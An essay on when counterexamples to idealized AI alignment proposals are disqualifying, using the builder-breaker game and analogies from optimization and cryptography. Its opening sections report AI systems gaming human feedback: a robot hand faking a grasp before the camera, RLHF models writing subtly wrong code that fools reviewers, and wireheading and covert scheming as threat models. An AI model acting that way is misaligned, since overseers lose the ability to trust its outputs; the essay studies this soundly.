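# When a counterexample to an idealized alignment proposal should count as disqualifying

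## Idealized proposals, counterexamples and the builder-breaker game

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Alignment proposals are plans for training or overseeing a system so that it stays safe. Many start out idealized, meaning that they rest on assumptions everyone involved knows to be false or out of reach, such as unlimited computing power or an overseer who never makes a mistake. Physicists idealize in the same way when they leave out friction. Critics reply with counterexamples, which are situations that fit the proposal's assumptions, or break one of them, and end badly. It is often unclear whether a counterexample is disqualifying, meaning that it gives a good reason to drop the proposal, or only shows that the proposal makes a simplifying assumption.

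OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train on human approval. An algorithm shows a person, the grader, two short clips of a simulated robot and asks which comes closer to the goal. It uses the answers to work out a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, and then trains the robot to score well. About 900 answers, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In the idealized version, the grader always prefers the better clip, but real graders don't always do so. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help graders judge depth, and kept the method.

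Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something harder to patch. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the same idea applied to language models. On programming problems, training raised the share of answers that human reviewers approved by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely moved. Reviewers had ten minutes per program, and their rate of wrong verdicts went from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models had learned, among other things, to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests reviewers came up with. (The training signal was a stand-in for a reviewer: a program earned full reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers lean on a few simple tests.)

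These results cast serious doubt on a plan to reward whatever a reviewer approves in ten minutes. They don't refute a plan to reward correct answers, which the experiment never tested. Testing that plan at scale on hard tasks is impractical, because it would take experts with unlimited time to say which answers are correct. A proponent can therefore reply that the results refute only the idealization, and a critic can reply that there is no plan without it. This dispute is still relevant to recent proposals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output.

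### The game and its rules

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave this kind of dispute a fixed form, a game between a builder who proposes a training method and a breaker who looks for ways it could fail. The robot hand makes a complete round:

1. The builder proposes a method: reward the clips that graders prefer.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: a single camera that gives graders no sense of depth.
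3. The builder describes the behaviour that training ought to produce there: the hand grasps the object.
4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that training could produce instead: the hand hovers in front of the lens and earns the same approval.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, and may ask for more detail in order to find an inconsistency in it.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. In such a round, the breaker supplies a failure story, a step-by-step account of how the proposal could lead to a bad outcome.

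Breakers also idealize. Christiano and his co-authors build their test cases around an AI that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, and they say outright that no real model will be that neat. They defend the scenario because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a method presented as general ought to handle it. Objecting that a counterexample is unrealistic therefore doesn't settle much, at least when the proposal is unrealistic as well.

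Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, turned the game into a general way of examining safety arguments. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, asks the builder for an argument with five properties:

- It states its assumptions clearly.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
- There are as few assumptions as possible.
- Each step of the reasoning is sound.
- The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

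One reason to demand few assumptions is that the probabilities multiply. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. With ten it is about 60%. Extra arguments help. If three arguments each rest on a different pair of three assumptions, any one assumption can be false and one argument will still hold. Demski calls this a safety margin of one, and warns that people can inflate the number by counting arguments that were never convincing.

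One of the breaker's two jobs is to show that an assumption is implausible. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) does this for a published argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended. The argument's premise was that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers looked for ordinary mistakes with enormous effects. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars. Neither mistake required stealth. Knight Capital is the weaker example because the reviewers put the threshold for severe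 harm at a billion dollars, but CrowdStrike alone makes the premise doubtful as worded. One such case also suggests others. Demski makes it a rule of the game that a single counterexample may be improbable while the family it belongs to is too probable to ignore.

The breaker's other job is to find a gap in the reasoning, a situation in which every assumption is true and the outcome is still bad. Suppose that every grade a system receives in training is correct. A system that has learned the task and one that has learned to predict the grader and give the expected answer would both get perfect grades, so the grades can't be used to distinguish them. A perfect overseer during training would therefore not close the gap by itself. Demski describes one attempt to close it, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who would let people also grade imagined situations, including ones in which the system tampers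 with its own feedback. The breaker answers that the system might manipulate the people who grade these situations.

Demski's point is that reward signals alone cannot rule out an AI "wireheading", which means seizing control of its own reward signal. Any plan that depends on this not happening must therefore give another reason why it won't. A newcomer could easily conclude that alignment researchers expect AIs to wirehead, but Demski's claim is weaker than a forecast and harder to refute.

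Objections should start broad and become technical later. While the plan is still a paragraph of English, a good counterexample targets the central idea and rules out as many similar plans as it can. If the breaker can find only technical faults, that is usually good news for the builder, because it suggests the plan is plausible enough for the details to matter. Sometimes the breaker has a vague sense that the whole plan is doomed but can't yet say why. Christiano and colleagues likewise leave most details open, provided either side could fill them in on request, much as a mathematician sketches a proof. Demski regards the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that works. Alex Turner, a fellow researcher, objected that it can steer people away from promising methods too early.

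### Worst case and average case

Researchers differ on how improbable a counterexample can be and still count. Demski imagines a builder whose plan needs at least one of several coins to land heads. With ten coins, all of them land tails about once in a thousand tries, which may be far too often if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the risk is small enough to ignore. Christiano and colleagues drop a method as soon as they find any case in which it fails. Some notation helps distinguish these two standards.

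Write $L(x)$ for the harm that a method does in situation $x$. The worst-case standard names a class of situations $X$ and a limit $b$, and requires

$$\max_{x \in X} L(x) \le b.$$

The average-case standard names a probability distribution $D$ over situations and a limit $a$, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)] \le a,$$

where the left-hand side is the mean harm, with each situation weighted by its probability.

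Suppose the worst-case limit is $b = 10$ and the average-case limit is $a = 0.01$. If a method does no harm in 999,999 of a million equally likely situations and harm of 1,000 in the remaining one, its mean harm is 0.001. It passes the average-case standard, but its worst harm is 100 times the worst-case limit. A method that always does harm of 1 passes the worst-case standard, but its mean harm is 100 times the average-case limit. If the limits were equal ($a = b$) and $D$ covered only situations in $X$, any method that passed the worst-case standard would also pass the average-case standard, because a mean cannot exceed the largest value averaged.

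Much of the disagreement about counterexamples is disagreement about $X$ and $D$. A builder can escape a counterexample by leaving it out of $X$, and $D$ may change once someone starts optimizing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers train AI research agents for human approval, the agents' remaining mistakes will cluster among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is adversarial selection, in which a search process favours the cases where a safeguard fails, whether or not anyone intends harm. If such a search raises the frequency of the one bad situation in the example above from one in a million to one in ten, the mean harm rises from 0.001 to 100 even though the method is the same. The old average does not measure the harm to expect under the new conditions.

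Some proposals accept an average-case guarantee and limit themselves to settings where that is good enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to show that a system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases. They separately claim that the system operates in a low-stakes setting, where a few errors cannot do unacceptable damage before retraining corrects them. They acknowledge that this part of the argument fails in a high-stakes setting.

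### Musgrave's three kinds of false assumption

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions on the ground that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had conflated three kinds of assumption. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, retells Musgrave's example of an economist who says "assume that the budget is balanced". This is a negligibility assumption if the economist means that a surplus or deficit makes no detectable difference to the matter at hand, a domain assumption if they mean that the theory applies only where the budget is balanced, and a heuristic assumption if they mean to ignore any imbalance for now and account for it later. The debate proposal of Buhl and colleagues, in which two AI systems argue in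 front of a human judge and training rewards the winner, contains one assumption of each kind.

Their sketch makes the negligibility assumption that judges' random errors will average out over training. A critic of such an assumption has to show that the neglected factor matters. Wen and colleagues showed this for plain approval training, where reviewers' errors became more frequent with training and so were not random noise. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, and misleading language became more common.

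The low-stakes setting is an assumption about the domain in which a proposal is meant to work. A story about an AI failing while it runs a power grid is therefore not a counterexample to a proposal for a research assistant in a sealed data centre. The critic needs to describe a failure inside the domain, or argue that the domain is too small to be useful or that developers won't stay in it.

The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power is heuristic. Early theoretical results on debate relied on it, but Buhl and colleagues call it unrealistic and ask instead that one debater need only modestly more computation than the other (a polynomial factor). Relaxing the idealization means replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Pointing out that real debaters have limited computing power shows only that this work remains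 to be done. It becomes a serious objection if the conclusion fails under those limits.

Musgrave also conjectured that under criticism an assumption may shift from negligibility to domain to heuristic without anyone noticing. The assumption of a perfect overseer could easily shift in the same way. A proposal's defenders might first say that reviewers' mistakes are too small to matter. After a study like the one by Wen and colleagues, they might limit the proposal to tasks that reviewers can check. After another such study, they might call the perfect overseer a temporary device. Each change is legitimate but weakens the claim, and someone who misses it may believe that one proposal has survived every test.

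Some idealizations can be permanent. Caamaño Alegre contrasts Musgrave with the philosopher Uskali Mäki, who holds that a false assumption can be kept permanently if it isolates a single cause. Christiano and colleagues do something similar when they set aside the mistakes people make in labelling training data, because the problem they care about would remain even if people made none.

### Reject, restrict or repair

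Someone who accepts a counterexample can reject, restrict or repair the proposal. Rejecting it means dropping it and looking for a different idea. Restricting it means keeping it for fewer situations or claiming less for it. Repairing it means changing the method or the argument so that the counterexample no longer works, then playing another round. In 2017, OpenAI could have given up on human approval or kept to tasks that people can judge from a video clip, but it chose to repair the method by drawing the white lines.

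Barrett and colleagues' review found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes keeping preference training but auditing people's approval against independent measures of how well they are overseeing the system.

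Whether a counterexample rejects a proposal or only restricts it depends on what counts as the proposal. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they turn to other approaches. This rejects a plan to automate alignment research that way, but it only restricts the use of human feedback in general, because people judge plenty of tasks well. A repair may cover only the failure that prompted it. For example, the white lines dealt with depth perception, but they would not help with a program that is wrong but passes every test its reviewer thinks to write.

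## Linear approximations in optimization: a false assumption that does no harm

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, depends on an assumption that is almost never true. To lower a function $f$, such as a network's error on its training data, the method treats the curved function as a straight line that touches it at the current point $x_t$:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_t) + \nabla f(x_t)\cdot(x - x_t).$$

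The gradient $\nabla f(x_t)$ is the slope at that point, or a list of slopes if there are several variables. The method then moves downhill by some multiple $\eta$ of the gradient, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla f(x_t).$$

A breaker could easily find a counterexample to the linear approximation. A sloping line has no lowest point, so an optimizer that minimized the line itself would run to infinity, even on $f(x) = x^2$, which is lowest at 0. The counterexample is valid, and it works for any function that isn't flat at the starting point. But nobody gives up gradient descent because of it, since the line only has to be roughly right for the length of one step.

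### How wrong the line can be

*Gradient descent and descent lemmas* (Farina, 2025) starts from a limit on how quickly the slope can change. A function is $L$-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. After a move of length $s$, the slope has therefore changed by at most $Ls$. Adding up these changes along the move shows that the function differs from its linear approximation by at most $\frac{L}{2}s^2$.

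Halving the step halves the improvement that the line predicts, but it cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. For short enough steps the improvement must win. A gradient step has length $\eta\|\nabla f(x_t)\|$, and putting this into the bound gives

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2.$$

The bracket is positive whenever $\eta$ is below $2/L$, so every such step lowers the function unless the gradient is zero. When $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, the true improvement is at least half the predicted improvement.

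If $f(x) = x^2$ and we start at $x = 1$, the function's value is 1, its slope is 2, and the tangent line is $2x - 1$. Since $L = 2$, the limit on the step size is 1.

| Step size | New $x$ | Value predicted by the line | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −5 | 4 | 9 |

At step size 0.1, the linear prediction is nearly right. At 1, it predicts a large improvement but the step produces none, and at 1.5 the step increases the function's value. Further steps at 1.5 would take $x$ to 4, then −8, then 16. At 0.5, the line predicts a negative value, which is impossible for a square, but the step lands exactly on the minimum. An absurd prediction can still lead to a good decision if the method uses it only to choose a direction.

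The linear approximation is what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, because it holds only near the current point. The counterexample in which the optimizer runs to infinity lies outside that domain.

### A gap in the proof that didn't sink the method

Keeping the step size below $2/L$ is sufficient to lower the function, but not necessary. The course notes *Convergence analysis* give an example in which much larger steps still lower the function, because the bound describes that curve poorly. Neural networks are a more striking example.

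*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) tracks the sharpness of the training loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction. If the loss were exactly quadratic, a sharpness above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, would make gradient descent swing from side to side by ever larger amounts, so one would expect successful training to stay below that threshold. In a typical run, on an image-recognition network with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness passed the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The swings began as predicted and the loss rose, but then the sharpness fell back below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run.

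The explanation is the third-order term of the loss, which both the linear and quadratic approximations leave out. When the network's parameters swing back and forth across a steep valley, this term pushes them towards places where the valley is less steep. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the averaged path of training for losses with a very sharp valley. The derivation is formal and not yet a proof, and Berthier notes that the prediction fails on some artificially constructed functions. Cohen and colleagues' analysis also covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is simpler than usual practice.

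So the textbook guarantee doesn't explain why gradient descent works on neural networks. A breaker who pointed out that real training violates the guarantee's main condition would have found a gap in the argument, but would have been wrong to conclude that the method fails. Developers could find out that it works because they can measure the training loss directly. If a run diverges, they can go back to a saved copy of the model and use a smaller step.

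### Trust regions

Trust-region methods build this kind of checking into the algorithm. They minimize a simple model of the function, but only within a set distance of the current point, called the trust-region radius. NEOS Guide's *Trust-Region Methods* motivates the limit with a model that falls forever, which it calls "obviously a poor model" for large steps. This is the same observation that looked like a refutation.

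After choosing a step, the algorithm computes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual reduction}}{\text{predicted reduction}}.$$

*Trust-Region Methods* (Chen, 2025) describes a version in which the algorithm cuts the radius to a quarter of its size if the ratio is below 1/4. If the ratio is above 3/4 and the step used the full radius, the algorithm doubles the radius, up to a ceiling. If the function went up, the algorithm rejects the step and stays where it was.

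Chen uses a quadratic model, but the straight line will do for $x^2$. Start again at $x = 1$, with a radius of 2:

1. The line sends the algorithm to −1 and predicts a reduction of 4. The actual reduction is 0, so the algorithm rejects the step and cuts the radius to 0.5.
2. From 1 it now moves to 0.5. The predicted reduction is 1 and the actual one 0.75, so it accepts the step and keeps the radius.
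3. From 0.5 it moves to 0, the minimum.

The algorithm did not require the value of $L$. It began with a radius that was far too large, and one failed step was enough to show this.

Reinforcement learning has a particular need for such limits. A policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, also determines which situations the system meets next. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, estimate how good a changed policy will be by pretending that it will meet the same situations as the old one. This is false, but for very small changes it is accurate in the way that a tangent line is. They proved that the error is at most

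$$\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\alpha$ measures the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any situation, $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which one action can be better or worse than the old policy's average, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to the future. The error again grows with the square of the step.

The constant is very large, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in their experiments, a policy change of only $\alpha = 0.01$ could leave the true reward as much as $3.96\epsilon$ below the estimate. Steps small enough to keep the guarantee would be too small to be useful. Schulman and colleagues therefore capped the average change in the policy at a value that worked in practice, and shortened any step that broke the cap or failed to improve the estimate. They report that without this last check, an occasional large step caused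 "a catastrophic degradation of performance". Simulated robots trained with the check learned to swim, hop and walk, while those trained by a similar method with a fixed penalty instead of the cap never learned to hop or walk forwards. The check uses the estimate and not the true reward, which is measured only when the new policy runs and produces fresh data.

Trust region policy optimization is now mostly of historical interest for language models, because it requires too much computation at that scale. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) traces how it led to proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, and to a variant called GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. Both use clipping, so once the probability of a sampled token (a word or piece of a word) has changed by more than a set proportion, often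 20%, training stops rewarding further change in that direction.

Clipping is a loose substitute for a trust region. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) notes that clipping does not explicitly enforce one. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the probability ratio it relies on can be a poor measure of how much the model has changed. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81 and clipping does not limit the update, although the model's behaviour has changed a great deal. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although hardly any probability has moved. Their alternative estimates the shift in probability directly, and it trained more stably than GRPO in their tests. PPO still remained the standard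 method, so here too people kept a method whose safeguard has known counterexamples and worked on improving the safeguard.

### Corners

Linear programming also uses straight lines, but it treats them as accurate everywhere. It finds the lowest value of a linear cost subject to linear constraints, such as "at least 4 grams of fibre". Since the cost falls at a constant rate in some direction, moving further in that direction always lowers it until a constraint gets in the way. The solution is therefore normally at a corner, where several constraints meet. If someone forgot a constraint, the solution will go as far past the missing limit as the remaining constraints allow.

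In the textbook example *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes. It can use carrots, white cabbage and pickled cucumbers, which are counted as very cheap because the restaurant will probably never sell its stock of them. The cheapest solution costs 7 cents per dish and uses 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber. It meets the requirements for vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre exactly, so it is a corner of the feasible region. The constraints left out that a dish shouldn't come with more than half a pound of pickles.

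The obvious repair is to cap the amount of cucumber. A cap of 50 g raises the cost to 9.5 cents. Every cheapest dish then contains exactly 50 g, so the cap needs to be right.

The same textbook repeats, with some reservation, a story about George Dantzig, who developed the simplex method for solving such problems. Dantzig tried to optimize his own diet, and the program recommended several litres of vinegar a day. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next solution was built on about 200 bouillon cubes. Each repair addressed only the food that had prompted it, not the general problem. The search for the lowest cost acts as adversarial selection, even with no adversary, because it favours whichever food the constraints describe worst.

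Gradient steps also go to extremes. With a linear model, a trust-region step always uses the whole radius, as each step in the $x^2$ example did. But a good trust region is small enough that the linear approximation is still roughly right at its edge, while in the diet problem, the edge of the feasible region can be far beyond any meal that the person who wrote the constraints had in mind.

Dantzig came to no harm because he checked the answer before acting on it, and the mistake was easy to see. A diet that looked sensible but lacked a nutrient nobody had listed would have been harder to catch.

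### What an alignment proposal may lack

Gradient descent works despite its false assumption of linearity because the error is bounded, each step is limited, and the result can be checked against the true function after each step. The neural network results suggest that the check can partly make up for a missing bound. Someone who defends the assumption of a perfect overseer by comparing it to a linear approximation needs counterparts to the bound, the step limit, and the check.

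Nobody has a constant like $L$ for human judgement, and no theorem limits how large the error in that judgement can get as training changes the model. Wen and colleagues found that reviewers' rate of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained for approval, so the error does grow.

Step limits are easier to obtain. PPO provides a rough one, and developers can also release a system gradually. But many small steps can add up to a large change. This is fine in gradient descent because each step uses a new slope, computed from the function that matters. If the slope comes from a reviewer's approval instead, shorter steps may only delay the same bad outcome. Some proposals don't take steps at all. A system that searches every possible plan for the one its grader rates highest goes straight to the extreme, like the diet program.

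The most serious gap in the analogy with alignment is the lack of a true function to check against. A trust-region method works because it compares the predicted reduction with an actual reduction that doesn't depend on the prediction. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval rose and correctness did not keep up, so an algorithm that measured actual improvement by approval would have accepted the step and perhaps enlarged the radius.

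Checking must also do little harm and be reversible. The algorithm can work out that $x^2$ equals 4 at −2 and return to 1 without hurting anyone, but an AI system that has taken an irreversible action cannot go back. Buhl and colleagues try to meet this condition in their debate proposal by assuming a low-stakes setting, but even there someone has to notice the errors.

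## The simplex method and random oracles: two contrived counterexamples with different fates

Dantzig's litres of vinegar came from a missing constraint; the simplex method had solved the program correctly. A more troubling counterexample, to the method itself, dates from 1972, and most people who use the method ignore it. In 1998 cryptographers found a counterexample to one of their own idealizations, and many of them ignored that too, but in 2025 an attack derived from it broke a commercial product.

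### Every corner of the cube

The simplex method looks for the solution to a linear program by moving from corner to corner of its feasible region. It starts at one corner and, if an edge there leads to a better value, follows that edge to the next corner. When no edge leads to an improvement, it has found the solution. Each move is called a pivot step, and a pivot rule chooses the edge when several would help.

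The mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty distorted a cube so that a standard pivot rule climbs through every corner before it reaches the best one. A cube has 8 corners in three dimensions and $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, discuss a version that is easy to check by hand. The task is to make $x_d$ as large as possible, subject to

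$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad \varepsilon x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{j-1} \quad (j = 2, \dots, d),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1/2. A pivot rule called Bland's rule takes the lowest-numbered variable whose change would help. With $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, it produces this walk:

| Corner | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (to maximize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
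| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 1 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last corner is next to the first, so raising $x_3$ from 0 to 1 would have solved the problem in one step, but under the rule the method raises $x_1$ instead. Each extra dimension doubles the number of steps, because the method visits every corner of the cube's bottom face, then moves to the top face and visits the corners there in reverse order. With 50 variables and a million steps per second, the method would take more than 35 years.

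In 1979 W. H. Cunningham proposed a pivot rule that takes the variables in turn. It avoids the exponential number of steps on these cubes, but David Avis and Oliver Friedmann later found other programs on which it also takes exponentially many steps. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that such constructions now exist for almost every major pivot rule. On programs solved in practice, though, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

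A strict worst-case standard would have rejected the simplex method in 1972. A few years later, it would have favoured the ellipsoid method, whose running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but which is slow in practice. Interior-point methods from the 1980s have a similar guarantee and work well, but linear programming software still includes the simplex method.

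### Why is the simplex method fast?

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to explain this with average-case analysis. They drew the constraints at random and proved that the expected number of steps was polynomial. But real programs have structure that random ones lack. In most real programs, for instance, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the constraint table are non-zero. An average over random programs is therefore weak evidence about how many steps a real one, such as an airline's crew schedule, will take.

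In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, which combines the two standards. An adversary chooses the worst program it can, and then random noise slightly changes every number in it. If $T(P)$ is the number of pivot steps on program $P$, and $G$ is random noise that $\sigma$ scales up or down, the quantity to bound is

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_G\left[\,T(P + \sigma G)\,\right].$$

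Smoothed analysis is close to worst-case analysis when $\sigma$ is very small, and close to average-case analysis when $\sigma$ is so large that the noise outweighs the program's original numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method's expected number of steps is polynomial in the size of the program and in $1/\sigma$. Many researchers concluded that when the method is slow on a program, almost any small change to the program's numbers would make it fast.

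The original bound was far too large to predict anything. For $d$ variables and $n$ constraints it was of the order of $\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86}$. With 10 variables, 20 constraints and $\sigma = 0.01$, that comes to about $10^{227}$ steps, although such a program has at most 184,756 corners. Bach and Huiberts brought the bound down to the order of

$$\sigma^{-1/2}\, d^{11/4}\, (\log n)^{7/4},$$

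or about 38,000 in the same example if we ignore constant factors. They also proved that on some programs with very many constraints, every pivot rule needs a number of steps that grows almost as fast as $\sigma^{-1/2}$ when the noise shrinks. As far as the noise is concerned, then, the bound is nearly the best possible.

A tight bound explains little if the model is wrong, and *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, which Huiberts co-wrote, argues that it is. Adding noise to every entry turns all the zeros into non-zeros, so the smoothed programs look nothing like real ones. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, the cube with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ still forces Bland's rule through the same long walk, so the cube is less fragile than it seemed. The theory also gives better guarantees for noisier data, while software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. Real programs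 also cannot always tolerate noise. In one standard test program, independent random changes of 0.1% to a constraint's coefficients make the original solution miss that constraint's requirement by 150% on average.

Bach and colleagues propose starting from what the software does. They read textbooks, manuals and source code, interviewed developers, and then proved a polynomial bound for a simplex method with features they had found this way, such as small numerical tolerances. This seems a better explanation because someone can check its assumptions against real programs. But engineers already trusted the method because they had seen it run fast for decades, and the counterexample never gave them a reason to expect otherwise.

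### A random function that nobody can write down

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, of 256 bits for example, that looks random. Anyone can compute it, but recovering the input from the output is practically impossible. It is hard to prove much about schemes that use real hash functions, so cryptographers often analyse them in the random oracle model. This model replaces the hash function with a truly random function, and everyone, including the attacker, can learn its values only by asking an oracle for them one at a time. After the proof, the designers put a real hash function back in.

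Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who set out this method in 1993, warned that a proof in the model does not guarantee that the real scheme is secure. Many cryptographers still believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disproved this by constructing signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function.

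They begin with a simpler example. Let $f$ be a fixed, real hash function, and suppose a server queries the oracle for the hash of each message $m$ it receives and reveals its secret if the answer equals $f(m)$. In the random oracle model, a random 256-bit answer matches with probability $2^{-256}$, so the server is safe. If $f$ replaces the oracle, the answer always matches and the server reveals its secret to anyone who sends a message.

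Designers could avoid this by choosing the hash function at random after the scheme is fixed, but the full construction is insecure even then. In outline, the server now treats the message as a program and reveals its secret if the program correctly predicts the hash of that same message. No short program can predict a truly random function, but a real hash function is a short, public program, so an attacker can send the server a copy of it and obtain the secret.

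Nobody would build such a server. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same flaw. But their trick works on practically any cryptographic application, turning a secure scheme into one that is just as secure in the model but has no secure implementation. Because a scheme can have a proof in the model whether or not it has a secure implementation, something else has to explain why the schemes in use are secure.

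The three could not agree on what followed, and the paper ends with a separate conclusion from each. Ran Canetti held that the random oracle is a bad abstraction, because security in the model is a poor predictor of security outside it. Oded Goldreich thought of the model as a sanity check. In Goldreich's view, a scheme that fails in the model should be dropped, but passing is not evidence of security, and proofs in the model should be left out of published papers for the time being. Shai Halevi called the method a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards based on schemes with such a proof to those based on schemes without one. Halevi considered whether future attacks might show the method's success to be illusory, and said that this would become less likely the longer no attacks appeared.

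Most practitioners sided with Halevi, with good reason. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The random oracle model*, found no evidence that a proof's need for random oracles points to a weakness in the real protocol. They gave several examples of designers who changed a protocol to avoid random oracles and thereby introduced weaknesses that the original did not have. This is a strong argument against dropping the model, since a counterexample to one method does not show that the alternatives are safer. Critics still disagree. In his blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), Matthew Green calls such ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

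### The attack on Fiat-Shamir proofs

The Fiat-Shamir method, from 1986, relies heavily on this idealization. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a professor who has time to mark only 10 of 100 homework answers. The student locks each answer in a box, the professor draws 10 numbers from a hat, and the student opens those boxes. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all 10 opened answers are correct is about 1 in 1,700.

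This convinces the professor, but other people would have to trust that the draw was fair. With Fiat-Shamir, a hash of the locked boxes determines which ones to open, so the student can do the procedure alone and anyone can verify it later. But the student can also retry in private, changing a wrong answer and rehashing the boxes until the draw is lucky. A failure rate of 1 in 1,700 is therefore too high, and real systems need one so small that no feasible number of attempts would succeed. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the method secure in the random oracle model.

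Researchers soon found counterexamples outside the model. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed secure identification schemes that Fiat-Shamir turns into insecure signature schemes, whichever hash function it uses. These schemes were contrived too, and developers kept using Fiat-Shamir, including in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Blockchains are slow, so outside computers run computations for them and supply a proof that each result is correct.

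In 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, planned a prize for attacks on such proofs and asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the draft announcement. Rothblum replied that the wording was too loose, because contrived attacks had existed for decades. He found that the foundation's cryptographers didn't know about these attacks. He then worked with two of the cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, to attack a proof system that people actually used.

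The attack targets a proof system based on a protocol called GKR, which proves that a given program produces a given output. It uses a program that can compute the hash function, work out which of its own steps the verifier will inspect, and make those steps look right. The attack works with any hash function, and an attacker can hide the malicious part inside an ordinary program without changing its normal output. A homework-marking program altered in this way would still give every student the correct mark, but its owner could "prove" that it had passed a set of wrong answers.

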